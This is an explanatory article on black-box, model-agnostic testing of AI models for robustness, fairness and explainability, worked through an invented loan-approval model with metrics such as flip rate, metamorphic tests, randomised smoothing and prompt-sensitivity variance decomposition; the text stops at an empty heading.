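# Model-agnostic evaluation of AI models for robustness, fairness and explainability

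## What does it mean to test an AI model as a black box?

Model-agnostic evaluation means testing AI models with methods that do not depend on a model's internal structure. In its most common form, black-box testing, a tester sends inputs to the model, records the outputs and draws conclusions only from these inputs and outputs. Banks, regulators, software companies and researchers use such tests to examine three properties: robustness (whether decisions hold when inputs change), fairness (whether groups of people get comparable decisions) and explainability (whether people can get a true account of the decisions).

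A black-box tester treats a model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y = f(x)$. The input may be a row of numbers, a photograph or a paragraph, and the output a class, a number or more text. The definition is the same whether the model is a short decision tree or a network with billions of weights. It needs refining for language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and each answer is a single draw from a probability distribution.

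The example throughout is an invented lender whose model approves or refuses loans using four inputs: income, debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments), years employed and postcode. The tester has a file of 2,000 past applications, 1,600 from people in group A and 400 from people in group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The tester's file records each applicant's group, but the model does not receive it as an input, though postcode may partly stand in for it. Because group B is smaller, one changed decision moves its approval rate by 0.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.06 for group A, and at equal approval rates its sampling error is twice as large.

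### Model-agnostic and black-box

People often use "black-box" and "model-agnostic" as synonyms, partly because an influential early argument linked them. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed explaining any model by treating it as a black box. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that its tool is model-agnostic because the tool needs only black-box access. That inference is sound, but a method that works on every type of model can still need much more than queries.

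*xplainfi* (2026) describes leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which measures how much a feature matters by fitting the model once with the feature and once without it, then comparing the prediction errors. This works for both trees and neural networks, but the tester needs the training data and the learning algorithm. For the loan model, the tester would have to fit four new models besides the original. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) presents a newer variant that avoids the refitting by training many small models on random subsets of rows and features, then averaging those trained without the feature in question. The tester still has to control the training. LOCO also compares the lender's model with models the lender never used, so its result partly reflects the learning procedure.

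### What the interface returns

"Sees the outputs" can mean several things, and the differences affect how much data a test needs.

A tester learns least from a model that returns only a label. *Label Forensics* (2025) studies text classifiers of this kind, which give no confidence score or probability. If the loan model worked this way, a tester would see only "refuse" and could not tell whether an application narrowly missed approval or fell far short. An interface that also returns a score is far more informative. If a small cut in income lowers the score from 0.58 to 0.52, the tester can see that the change affected the model's output even though the decision stayed the same.

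*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much precision a tester loses when scores are hidden. It covers an intermediate case, in which the tester may ask once per example whether the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Calibration is the match between scores and actual frequencies, so about 80% of the cases a well-calibrated model scores 0.8 turn out positive. With $N$ examples and full scores, the bound on the squared error of a standard calibration estimate shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/3}$. With one threshold answer per example, the paper's bound shrinks only as $N^{-2/5}$. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes about 32 times as much data with full scores and about 316 times as much with threshold answers. These are upper bounds, and a better one-bit method may exist. The loss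 is much smaller for some other measures, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between score and outcome. There the extra variance is at most $1/(3N)$, which on 2,000 examples is a standard deviation of at most about 0.013.

The same paper shows how to ask threshold questions of a language model that hides its probabilities. Some interfaces let the customer add a constant to the raw score, or logit, of a chosen word before the model picks its answer. Suppose the model must answer "approve" or "refuse" and always gives the more likely answer. Subtracting 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) from the logit of "approve" makes the model answer "approve" only when that word's original probability was at least 0.8.

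Where an interface returns text and offers no such control, the tester can repeat a prompt and count the answers. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates the probability of each next word as its share of $m$ samples. If a language model approves the same application 12 times out of 16, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.11. Such a rough estimate is sometimes good enough. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which tests where a model came from, drew at most 16 samples per prompt and still got p-values below 0.001, because its test requires only a roughly correct ranking of the probabilities. However, 16 samples will miss an answer with a probability of one in a thousand about 98% of the time.

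### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the levels of access that much later work has adopted. The table applies these levels to the loan model.

| Access | What the tester has | What it allows | For the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the tester's choice, and the outputs | Test sets, manual attacks, searches by repeated query | Submit applications, record decisions |
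| Grey-box | Some internal information | Attacks guided by probabilities | Read selected intermediate values |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations, gradients | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training | Inspect and modify the model itself |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Review of data and methods | Check which past loans the developer trained on |

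Outside-the-box access, such as access to the vendor's documents, is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level. Someone who has all the documents but cannot query the model cannot run any test cases.

The line between black-box and grey-box access is less firm than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues class sampling probabilities as grey-box information, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. But *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) defines its black-box setting as an interface that returns a probability for every label. Similarly, *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) counts a competing technique as black-box only after adapting it to use probabilities instead of logits. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access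 as access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the model's weights, and its typical holder is a company that deploys someone else's model. The practical remedy is to treat everything the interface returns as output, and to state with every result what kinds of information it returned.

### Three different kinds of property

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps acceptable behaviour under a stated change of inputs or conditions. A robustness test compares $f(x)$ with $f(x')$, where $x'$ is the input after a deliberate change, called a perturbation. The test often doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the loan model, one might require that a 1% change in stated income alter no more than 2% of decisions. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, insist that a robustness claim specify the object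 under test, the condition and the acceptance criterion, since evidence about one type of change does not carry over to every other type. A claim that omits these details, such as "the model is robust", cannot be tested.

Owotogbe and colleagues define fairness as the extent to which a system avoids unjustified differences in outcomes between people or groups. Group measures compare decisions across many applicants. The simplest is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which here is A's approval rate minus B's. To calculate it, the tester needs to know each applicant's group, which the model never receives. Whether a difference is unjustified is a judgement that approval rates alone cannot settle.

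Explainability concerns whether people who must interpret or act on a model's outputs can understand them. Testers usually score a separate explanation rather than the model itself. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, or a simpler model that imitates the original. *Automated Testing of AI Models* (Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2021) fits a decision tree to a model's predictions and measures how often the two agree on held-out samples. On a census dataset about income, the tree matched the model 91.12% of the time, so it gave a different answer for about one person in eleven. Its paths averaged 11.4 decisions, with a maximum of 18. Even full agreement would not show that the tree is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drives the model's outputs, because two models can reach the same answers in different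 ways.

A loan model that refuses every applicant can pass tests of robustness, fairness and explainability yet be useless to lenders and borrowers. No perturbation changes its decisions, its demographic parity gap is zero, and "always refuse" explains it completely. Testers therefore measure accuracy as well.

### Tests, validations and audits

A test applies a fixed, repeatable procedure to a measurable characteristic. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, treats testing as one of many methods of evaluation. The same outline describes validation as checking whether a product meets the requirements of its intended use, so validation depends on knowing who will use the product and for what. In an audit, as Owotogbe and colleagues describe it, the auditor judges whether test results, logs and documents together support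 a stated claim, and states the limits of that judgement.

To test the loan model, an evaluator could change 2,000 incomes by 1% and count how many decisions change. To validate it, they would check that it suits this lender's applicants and types of loan. An auditor would ask whether the count, the choice of file and the developer's records justify the claim that the decisions are stable.

The meaning of "audit" also varies. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026, describes internal audit as examining whether a bank handles its models rigorously, generally without repeating the validation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most advanced AI developers as third-party work with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, an outsider who only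 queries a public product is not conducting an audit. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Why organisations test from outside

Evaluators often have no choice but to test a model as a black box. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that a bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or methodology, but still treats validating vendor products as an important part of managing the risk. The guidance is non-binding and does not cover generative AI. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* lists security, intellectual property and compliance as reasons vendors limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use even a model's output probabilities to work out its size and details of its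 architecture.

Other organisations could look inside their models but still prefer one procedure for all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a company can then replace its model and keep the same form of explanation, or compare its current model with a challenger of a very different type. If each model had its own specialised explainer, a difference in the results might come from the explainers rather than the models. But a black-box procedure gives up information about the model's internals. Aggarwal and colleagues concede that white-box techniques can be more effective, and Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

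### An early framework: IBM's AITest

In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues at IBM Research described AITest, a tool that combined accuracy, fairness and robustness tests in one pipeline for several kinds of model. Its steps for the loan model would be as follows.

1. The user registers the model by giving its web interface and a template for the inputs, and uploads the training data.
2. The user selects properties and thresholds. For group fairness the tool compares approval rates as a ratio, and by default it accepts values from 0.8 to 1.25.
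3. AITest generates applications. It estimates how the features in the training data vary, singly and together, and samples new rows from that pattern. It also fits a decision tree that imitates the model, then spreads the rows evenly over the tree's paths, so that unusual combinations, say a high income with heavy debt, get their share of tests.
4. The tool sends the rows to the model and marks each test case as passed or failed. A case is one row for accuracy, a pair of rows for individual discrimination and a whole set for group discrimination.
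5. The report gives the counts of passes and failures, the metrics, recommended actions, and the failed samples with explanations.

Step 1 already goes beyond pure black-box access because it uses training data, which is outside-the-box material. The individual discrimination test in step 4 changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. This lender's loan model never receives that attribute, so it would always pass, even if it discriminated through postcodes.

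Aggarwal and colleagues report that the generated cases covered on average 50% more decision paths than random data. They also ran the text tests on six clients' models and found problems in all six, but omitted the details for confidentiality.

Haldar and colleagues extended the tool to images and speech later that year. One of their results shows how much measured accuracy depends on the tester's choice of inputs. A standard classifier of handwritten digits was 99.8% accurate on ordinary images and at least 91% accurate under each of eleven fixed alterations, such as rotation, fog and blur. Its accuracy dropped to 10%, the rate of random guessing among ten digits, when the tool searched for noise that would cause errors, using each of the model's outputs to choose the next query.

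## How is robustness measured from inputs and outputs alone?

A robustness claim has four parts. In the earlier loan example, the lender's current model (object) must give the same decision (required behaviour) when stated income is 1% lower (change), with at most 2% of decisions altered (acceptance criterion). The object can also be the whole system, which may respond differently from the model alone if, for example, the lender's software rounds incomes before passing them on. Owotogbe and colleagues allow claims about either, and they separate deliberate attempts to cause errors from changes that occur naturally, such as noise or a new population of users.

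Each kind of input change needs its own test because it can exploit a different weakness. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained credit models on Lending Club data to resist one kind of manipulation, then tested them on others. They altered only features that an applicant can change. Training against gradient-based attacks worked well against other gradient-based attacks, but much less well against random corruption of the feature values. A lender that tested its model only against the attack used in training would overestimate the model's robustness.

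### Accuracy under perturbation, relative drop and flip rate

Suppose a tester has $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and makes a perturbed version $x_i'$ of each. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the basic measures are:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i')=y_i]$$

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

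$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of inputs for which } f(x_i') \text{ differs from } f(x_i)}{N}$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the drop is 9 percentage points and the relative drop is 10%.

The flip rate can be measured without knowing the correct answers, which matters in lending because a lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It also counts changes that cancel out in accuracy. If 30 right decisions become wrong and 30 wrong ones become right, accuracy stays the same although 60 people have received a different answer. However, a flip is not always an error, because any model with a cut-off must change its decision somewhere. A sensible criterion therefore allows some flips.

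For the loan model, the tester lowers each of the 2,000 incomes by 1%, recalculates the debt-to-income ratio to keep the application consistent, and submits both versions. Suppose 60 decisions change. The flip rate is then 60/2,000, or 3%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%. The whole interval lies above the permitted 2%, so the model fails. The interval assumes that the 2,000 applications are a random sample of the people the lender will serve, and it does not apply to a different population or to a 5% change in income.

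### Corruption tests at graded severity

In a corruption test, the tester damages labelled inputs in several ways, each at several strengths, and records the accuracy for every combination. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five severities. For each corruption, they added up a model's error rates over the severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. (They also divided flip rates by AlexNet's, so "flip rate" in their work is a ratio, and "flip probability" is the quantity defined above.)

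Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion about robustness depended on the measure they used. ResNet-50, a newer classifier than AlexNet, appeared more robust because its mean corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When they measured only the increase in errors from each model's own clean level, the ResNet models were, if anything, less robust than AlexNet.

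ImageNet-C is now a weak test of how models handle unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on web images have already seen blur and compression. They tested 58 models on six artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. The models' scores differed more than they had on ImageNet-C. To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they trained one strong model further on the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tiled pictures and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. The experiment also shows how much a developer can raise a benchmark score by training on its corruptions.

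*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of alteration and severity. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, mild glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The worst single result was a fall of 33.9 points from 88.4% accuracy on unaltered images, a relative drop of 38%. No model had a relative drop above 10% in more than 13 of the 133 settings, so an average over all settings would largely hide these failures. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and the newest commercial systems may have other weak points.

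*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) sets the strength of its corruptions before running any model, by measuring how similar the damaged images are to the originals, but it still warns that severity level 5 is not equally hard for every corruption. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object completely, in which case a wrong answer is not evidence against the model.

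Accuracy can also drop only slightly because a model makes little use of the images. Saxena and colleagues removed the images and found that accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. One model did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones, most likely because it was barely using them. Very low accuracy on clean inputs also limits how far a score can fall. In *BRUCE* (2026), a corruption benchmark of science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on one set of undamaged chemistry questions, so no corruption could lower its score, and calculating a relative drop would mean dividing by zero.

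Corruption tests also work on tables. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) examines models that predict disease from counts of gut bacteria. Its tests left the most informative bacteria untouched and altered the rest, for example by adding false traces of bacteria that were absent. All three types of alteration lowered performance across the six datasets. Likewise, someone testing the loan model should not assume the model is stable just because its most important input has not changed.

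### Tests on shifted data

A shift test compares a model's performance on familiar cases with its performance on real cases from a different population, place or period, rather than on altered copies as in a corruption test. For the loan model, the new cases might be applications from a region where the lender has just opened. The tester needs correct answers for both sets and cannot compute a flip rate, because the cases do not come in pairs.

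*Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of nine general-purpose models for tables. These models take a set of cases with known outcomes as input and predict the outcomes of new cases without further training. For one of the three datasets, on home-equity credit, the models received 2,220 past cases, then predicted repayment for 278 similar cases and for 6,914 from a group with a different overall repayment rate. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

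On the familiar credit cases, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74. Across all three datasets, the reported drops in AUC under shift ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, and the largest came when the models predicted lead poisoning for children at a different level of household poverty. Models with a higher AUC on familiar cases usually had a higher AUC on shifted ones. The smaller drops on the credit data could be due to chance, because the standard error of an AUC near 0.72 is about 0.03 with 278 cases.

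Performance can drop under shift even if a model is not fragile, because repayment may be harder for any model to predict in the new group. Training a second model on the new group and comparing the two would help distinguish this from fragility. AUC also measures only ranking. If the repayment rate falls, the loan model could rank applicants as well as before and still approve too many at its old cut-off.

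### Metamorphic tests

Often nobody knows the correct output for a test case, which software engineers call the oracle problem. A metamorphic test avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the general form: if inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy one relation, then the model's outputs $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ must satisfy another. The method dates from 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) stresses that once someone has defined a relation, testers can use it to check any number of automatically generated cases without labels.

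A natural relation for the loan model is that raising an applicant's income, with debts unchanged, must not lower the approval score.

1. Take an application $x$ and record its score $f(x)$.
2. Raise the income by 10% and recalculate the debt-to-income ratio, giving $x'$.
3. Record $f(x')$, and count a violation if $f(x') < f(x) - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance such as 0.01.
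4. Repeat for the other applications and report the share of violations.

The same idea makes the flip test above more informative. Cutting incomes by 1% should turn some approvals into refusals. If six of the 60 flips went from refusal to approval, those six would be hard to justify, even if the overall flip rate were low.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports how a model that predicts default responded to changes in applicants' credit scores. Lowering the scores by 10% raised the predicted probability of default by about 0.05 on average, and raising them by 10% lowered it by about 0.035. Both averages changed in the expected direction, but predictions for some applicants could still have moved the wrong way, so counting these violations is a stricter test.

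*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) counted violations for three models that predict heart disease. The models ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.849 to 0.900. Yet when the researchers increased ST depression, a warning sign on an electrocardiogram, the predicted risk fell for 77% to 87% of the 61 test patients. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations that conflict with medical knowledge. A violation rate this high is also a reason to check the data, because reversed outcome labels would produce the same pattern and leave the AUC unchanged.

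The second experiment by Wu and colleagues is weaker evidence than it first appears. They reversed the sign of every blood-pressure value, retrained the models and found that the AUC moved by at most 0.007. The violation rate for blood pressure fell from between 31% and 67% to zero, but only because a filter for impossible values rejected all 61 cases, so no test ran, as they acknowledge. A range check would have caught the negative blood pressures. The steady AUC was also correct, at least for logistic regression, because a model retrained on reversed values learns the opposite weight and makes the same predictions.

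Passing every metamorphic test is necessary for correctness but not sufficient: the model that refuses every applicant passes this one too.

### Searching for the worst case

Unlike the tests so far, which use changes chosen in advance, a worst-case search uses the model's outputs to choose each new query. The tester sets which inputs may change and by how much, then searches within those limits for a change that reverses the decision. The result is the share of cases in which the search succeeds. For a lender, the limits should reflect what an applicant could plausibly misstate. Without such limits, a high success rate is weak evidence of poor robustness, because a large enough change in income should alter a loan decision.

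Such searches can work even when the interface returns only a decision. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates between 95.7% and 100% for its method against eight models that predict credit-card approval. In the same comparison, a competing method succeeded against a decision tree 32.4% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the new method. The two trees were not identical (their accuracy before the attack was 85% and 77%), but the gap shows how much an estimate of robustness can depend on the search method.

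A failed search does not prove robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that it shows only that this particular attack found nothing. A harmful change may lie among inputs the search did not try, or finding it may take more queries than the budget allowed. Some defences also distort the signals that guide a search without removing the weakness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks, measured robustness fell for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

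### What no failures in 300 tests means

Random testing does support a numerical conclusion, though a modest one. Suppose a tester draws 300 applications at random, applies a random change to each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

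A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 failures in every 10,000 applications. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certificates of this general kind for regulators. They use queries alone to put an upper bound on the probability of failure, but only for a defined set of inputs. A low failure rate under random changes also does not protect against someone searching for the rare change that makes the model fail.

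### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee from queries

Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain a worst-case guarantee from queries alone. It builds a new model $g$ on top of the original model $f$. To classify an input, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, passes them all to $f$ and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

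Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top class has probability $p$ greater than one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change to $x$ smaller than the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so $R$ is 0.64.

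*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains why this works for any model. After smoothing, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, however erratic $f$ is. In the example, it starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit. The top class keeps its majority until $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ reaches zero, which takes a distance of at least 0.64.

The tester could apply this to the loan model by expressing income, debt-to-income ratio and years employed in standard deviations and holding the postcode fixed, since adding noise to a postcode makes no sense. If the standard deviation of income is 20,000, a radius of 0.64 covers any change of less than about 12,800 to income alone, and any combined change to the three inputs with a length below 0.64.

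The true $p$ is unknown, so the tester uses queries to estimate a lower bound on it. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.55. Certifying a large radius takes many queries. Even if every copy gets the same answer, a radius of $4\sigma$ at this confidence requires about 100,000 queries for a single input.

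The guarantee covers only the smoothed model $g$, so the lender's existing model $f$ could still reverse its decision after a tiny change to the same application. To benefit, the lender would have to make its real decisions with $g$, querying $f$ many times per applicant. Those decisions would be stable within the radius but could still be wrong.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best smoothed model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a guarantee at that radius. For a radius of 3, the guaranteed share was 12%. (A radius of 1 allows one colour value of one pixel to change from its minimum to its maximum.) These models were trained on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that guaranteed accuracy falls sharply without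 such training. The theorem holds for any model, but an outside tester who cannot retrain the model may obtain only very small radii.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images, at 100,000 queries each, would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Lin and colleagues cut the computation per image nearly tenfold, but their method uses the model's internal features and final-layer weights, so it needs white-box access. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces computation by replacing most of the certificates with faster estimates, calibrated so that they fail for no more than a chosen share of inputs. With such a method, the lender would know roughly how many applicants might lack the promised protection, but not which ones.

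## How much do language models' answers change when only the wording changes?

Suppose the lender considers a language model that reads each application as a paragraph and answers "approve" or "refuse". The original loan model takes four inputs, so a tester can state exactly what differs between two test cases. But people can word the same facts in countless ways, so any test of the language model covers only a small sample of those wordings.

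Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a changed answer alone does not show that the wording mattered. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, note that some models' answers vary even when the temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, is zero and the random seed is fixed.

The tester must also show that a rewording kept the meaning. Someone who has worked "about five years" may have worked four and a half, so a model that distinguishes this from "five years" is not necessarily at fault. (Changing the applicant's name or sex is a test for discrimination, which needs a different design.)

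### Eight models on altered questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Meta, altered questions from existing benchmarks in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models. For each family of changes, the table shows the largest fall in accuracy, in percentage points, that any single change caused. Accuracy is averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA.

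| Family | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing minor words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new syntax or a free rewording, written by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0 to 1.2 |

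Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes and found five failures, so 99.8% passed. Some failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where a small change can alter the logic. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched the language model's 94% of the time. Given the 6% disagreement, the true failure rate could be well above 0.2%. About 98% of the experts' ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5.

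The headline result, a fall in average performance of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, a drop of 21.6 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. When the prompt also included worked examples, the quotation marks lowered accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below random guessing. Many of those answers were probably missing or in a form the scoring program could not read.

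The word-level results also depend on the settings. GPT-5's 9.3-point drop came from a test that gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make. Claude Opus 4.5's 6.5-point drop came from random runs of up to ten extra spaces, while typos lowered its score by 4.3 points. The 95% intervals for these two drops are wide because there were only six benchmarks, ranging from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models have since superseded both.

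Applying a single change to a benchmark altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes the commercial models and counts any swap in rank, even between two nearly equal models. Without worked examples in the prompt, the old and new rankings still had an average correlation above 0.8 for 13 of the 15 changes.

Romanou and colleagues also tested two tasks without answer options. In the coding task, word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its programs. On arithmetic problems, changing the wording raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. Sensitivity to wording can therefore make a benchmark score too low as well as too high.

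### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

To catch changes that cancel out in average accuracy, Romanou and colleagues use a variance decomposition instead of a flip rate. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{items}}\big(\mathrm{E}_{\text{wordings}}[Y]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{\text{items}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{wordings}}(Y)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

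Item difficulty is large when the model gets some questions right under every wording and others wrong under every wording. Prompt sensitivity is large when rewording a question changes whether the model answers it correctly. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by the total variance.

For example, suppose a language model decides four loan applications under four wordings, and 1 marks a correct decision.

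| Application | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.109 |

The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. Prompt sensitivity is the average of the last column, 0.109, which leaves 0.137 for item difficulty. The brittleness score is 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

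In the real data, the score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score depends on which wording changes are tested, and heavier typos would raise it.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes only 0.5% of the variance on MMLU to wording. One reason the figures differ so much is that Messing counts interactions between a wording and a particular question separately. In the loan table, the variance of the four wordings' average scores is 0.043, or 17% of the total. Another 27% of the total arises because a wording that fails on one application works on another. Romanou and colleagues include both amounts in prompt sensitivity.

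In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that such interactions made up 54% of the variability per example, and that one wording was rarely the best for every example. A lender that chose the most accurate wording overall would still get some applications wrong that another wording gets right.

### Random variation between runs

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their measure of prompt sensitivity also includes random variation. They acknowledge that it is an upper bound on the effect of wording, and the bound can be very loose. If wording had no effect and a model answered every question correctly with probability 0.75, its brittleness score would still be close to 100%.

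Repeated runs solve this problem. If $p_{iw}$ is the probability of a right answer to item $i$ under wording $w$, the prompt-sensitivity term splits in two:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{i}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{w}(p_{iw})\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{i,w}\big[p_{iw}(1-p_{iw})\big]}_{\text{random variation}}$$

For the imaginary model, the wording term is zero and random variation is 0.1875. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise distinguishes between noise from drawing a new answer to the same question and noise from sampling only some of the possible questions.

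Repeating a single prompt does not test whether rewording it would change the answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that selected genes very consistently when a prompt was repeated, but selected different ones when given a similar prompt. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been justified.

### Results on models released in 2026

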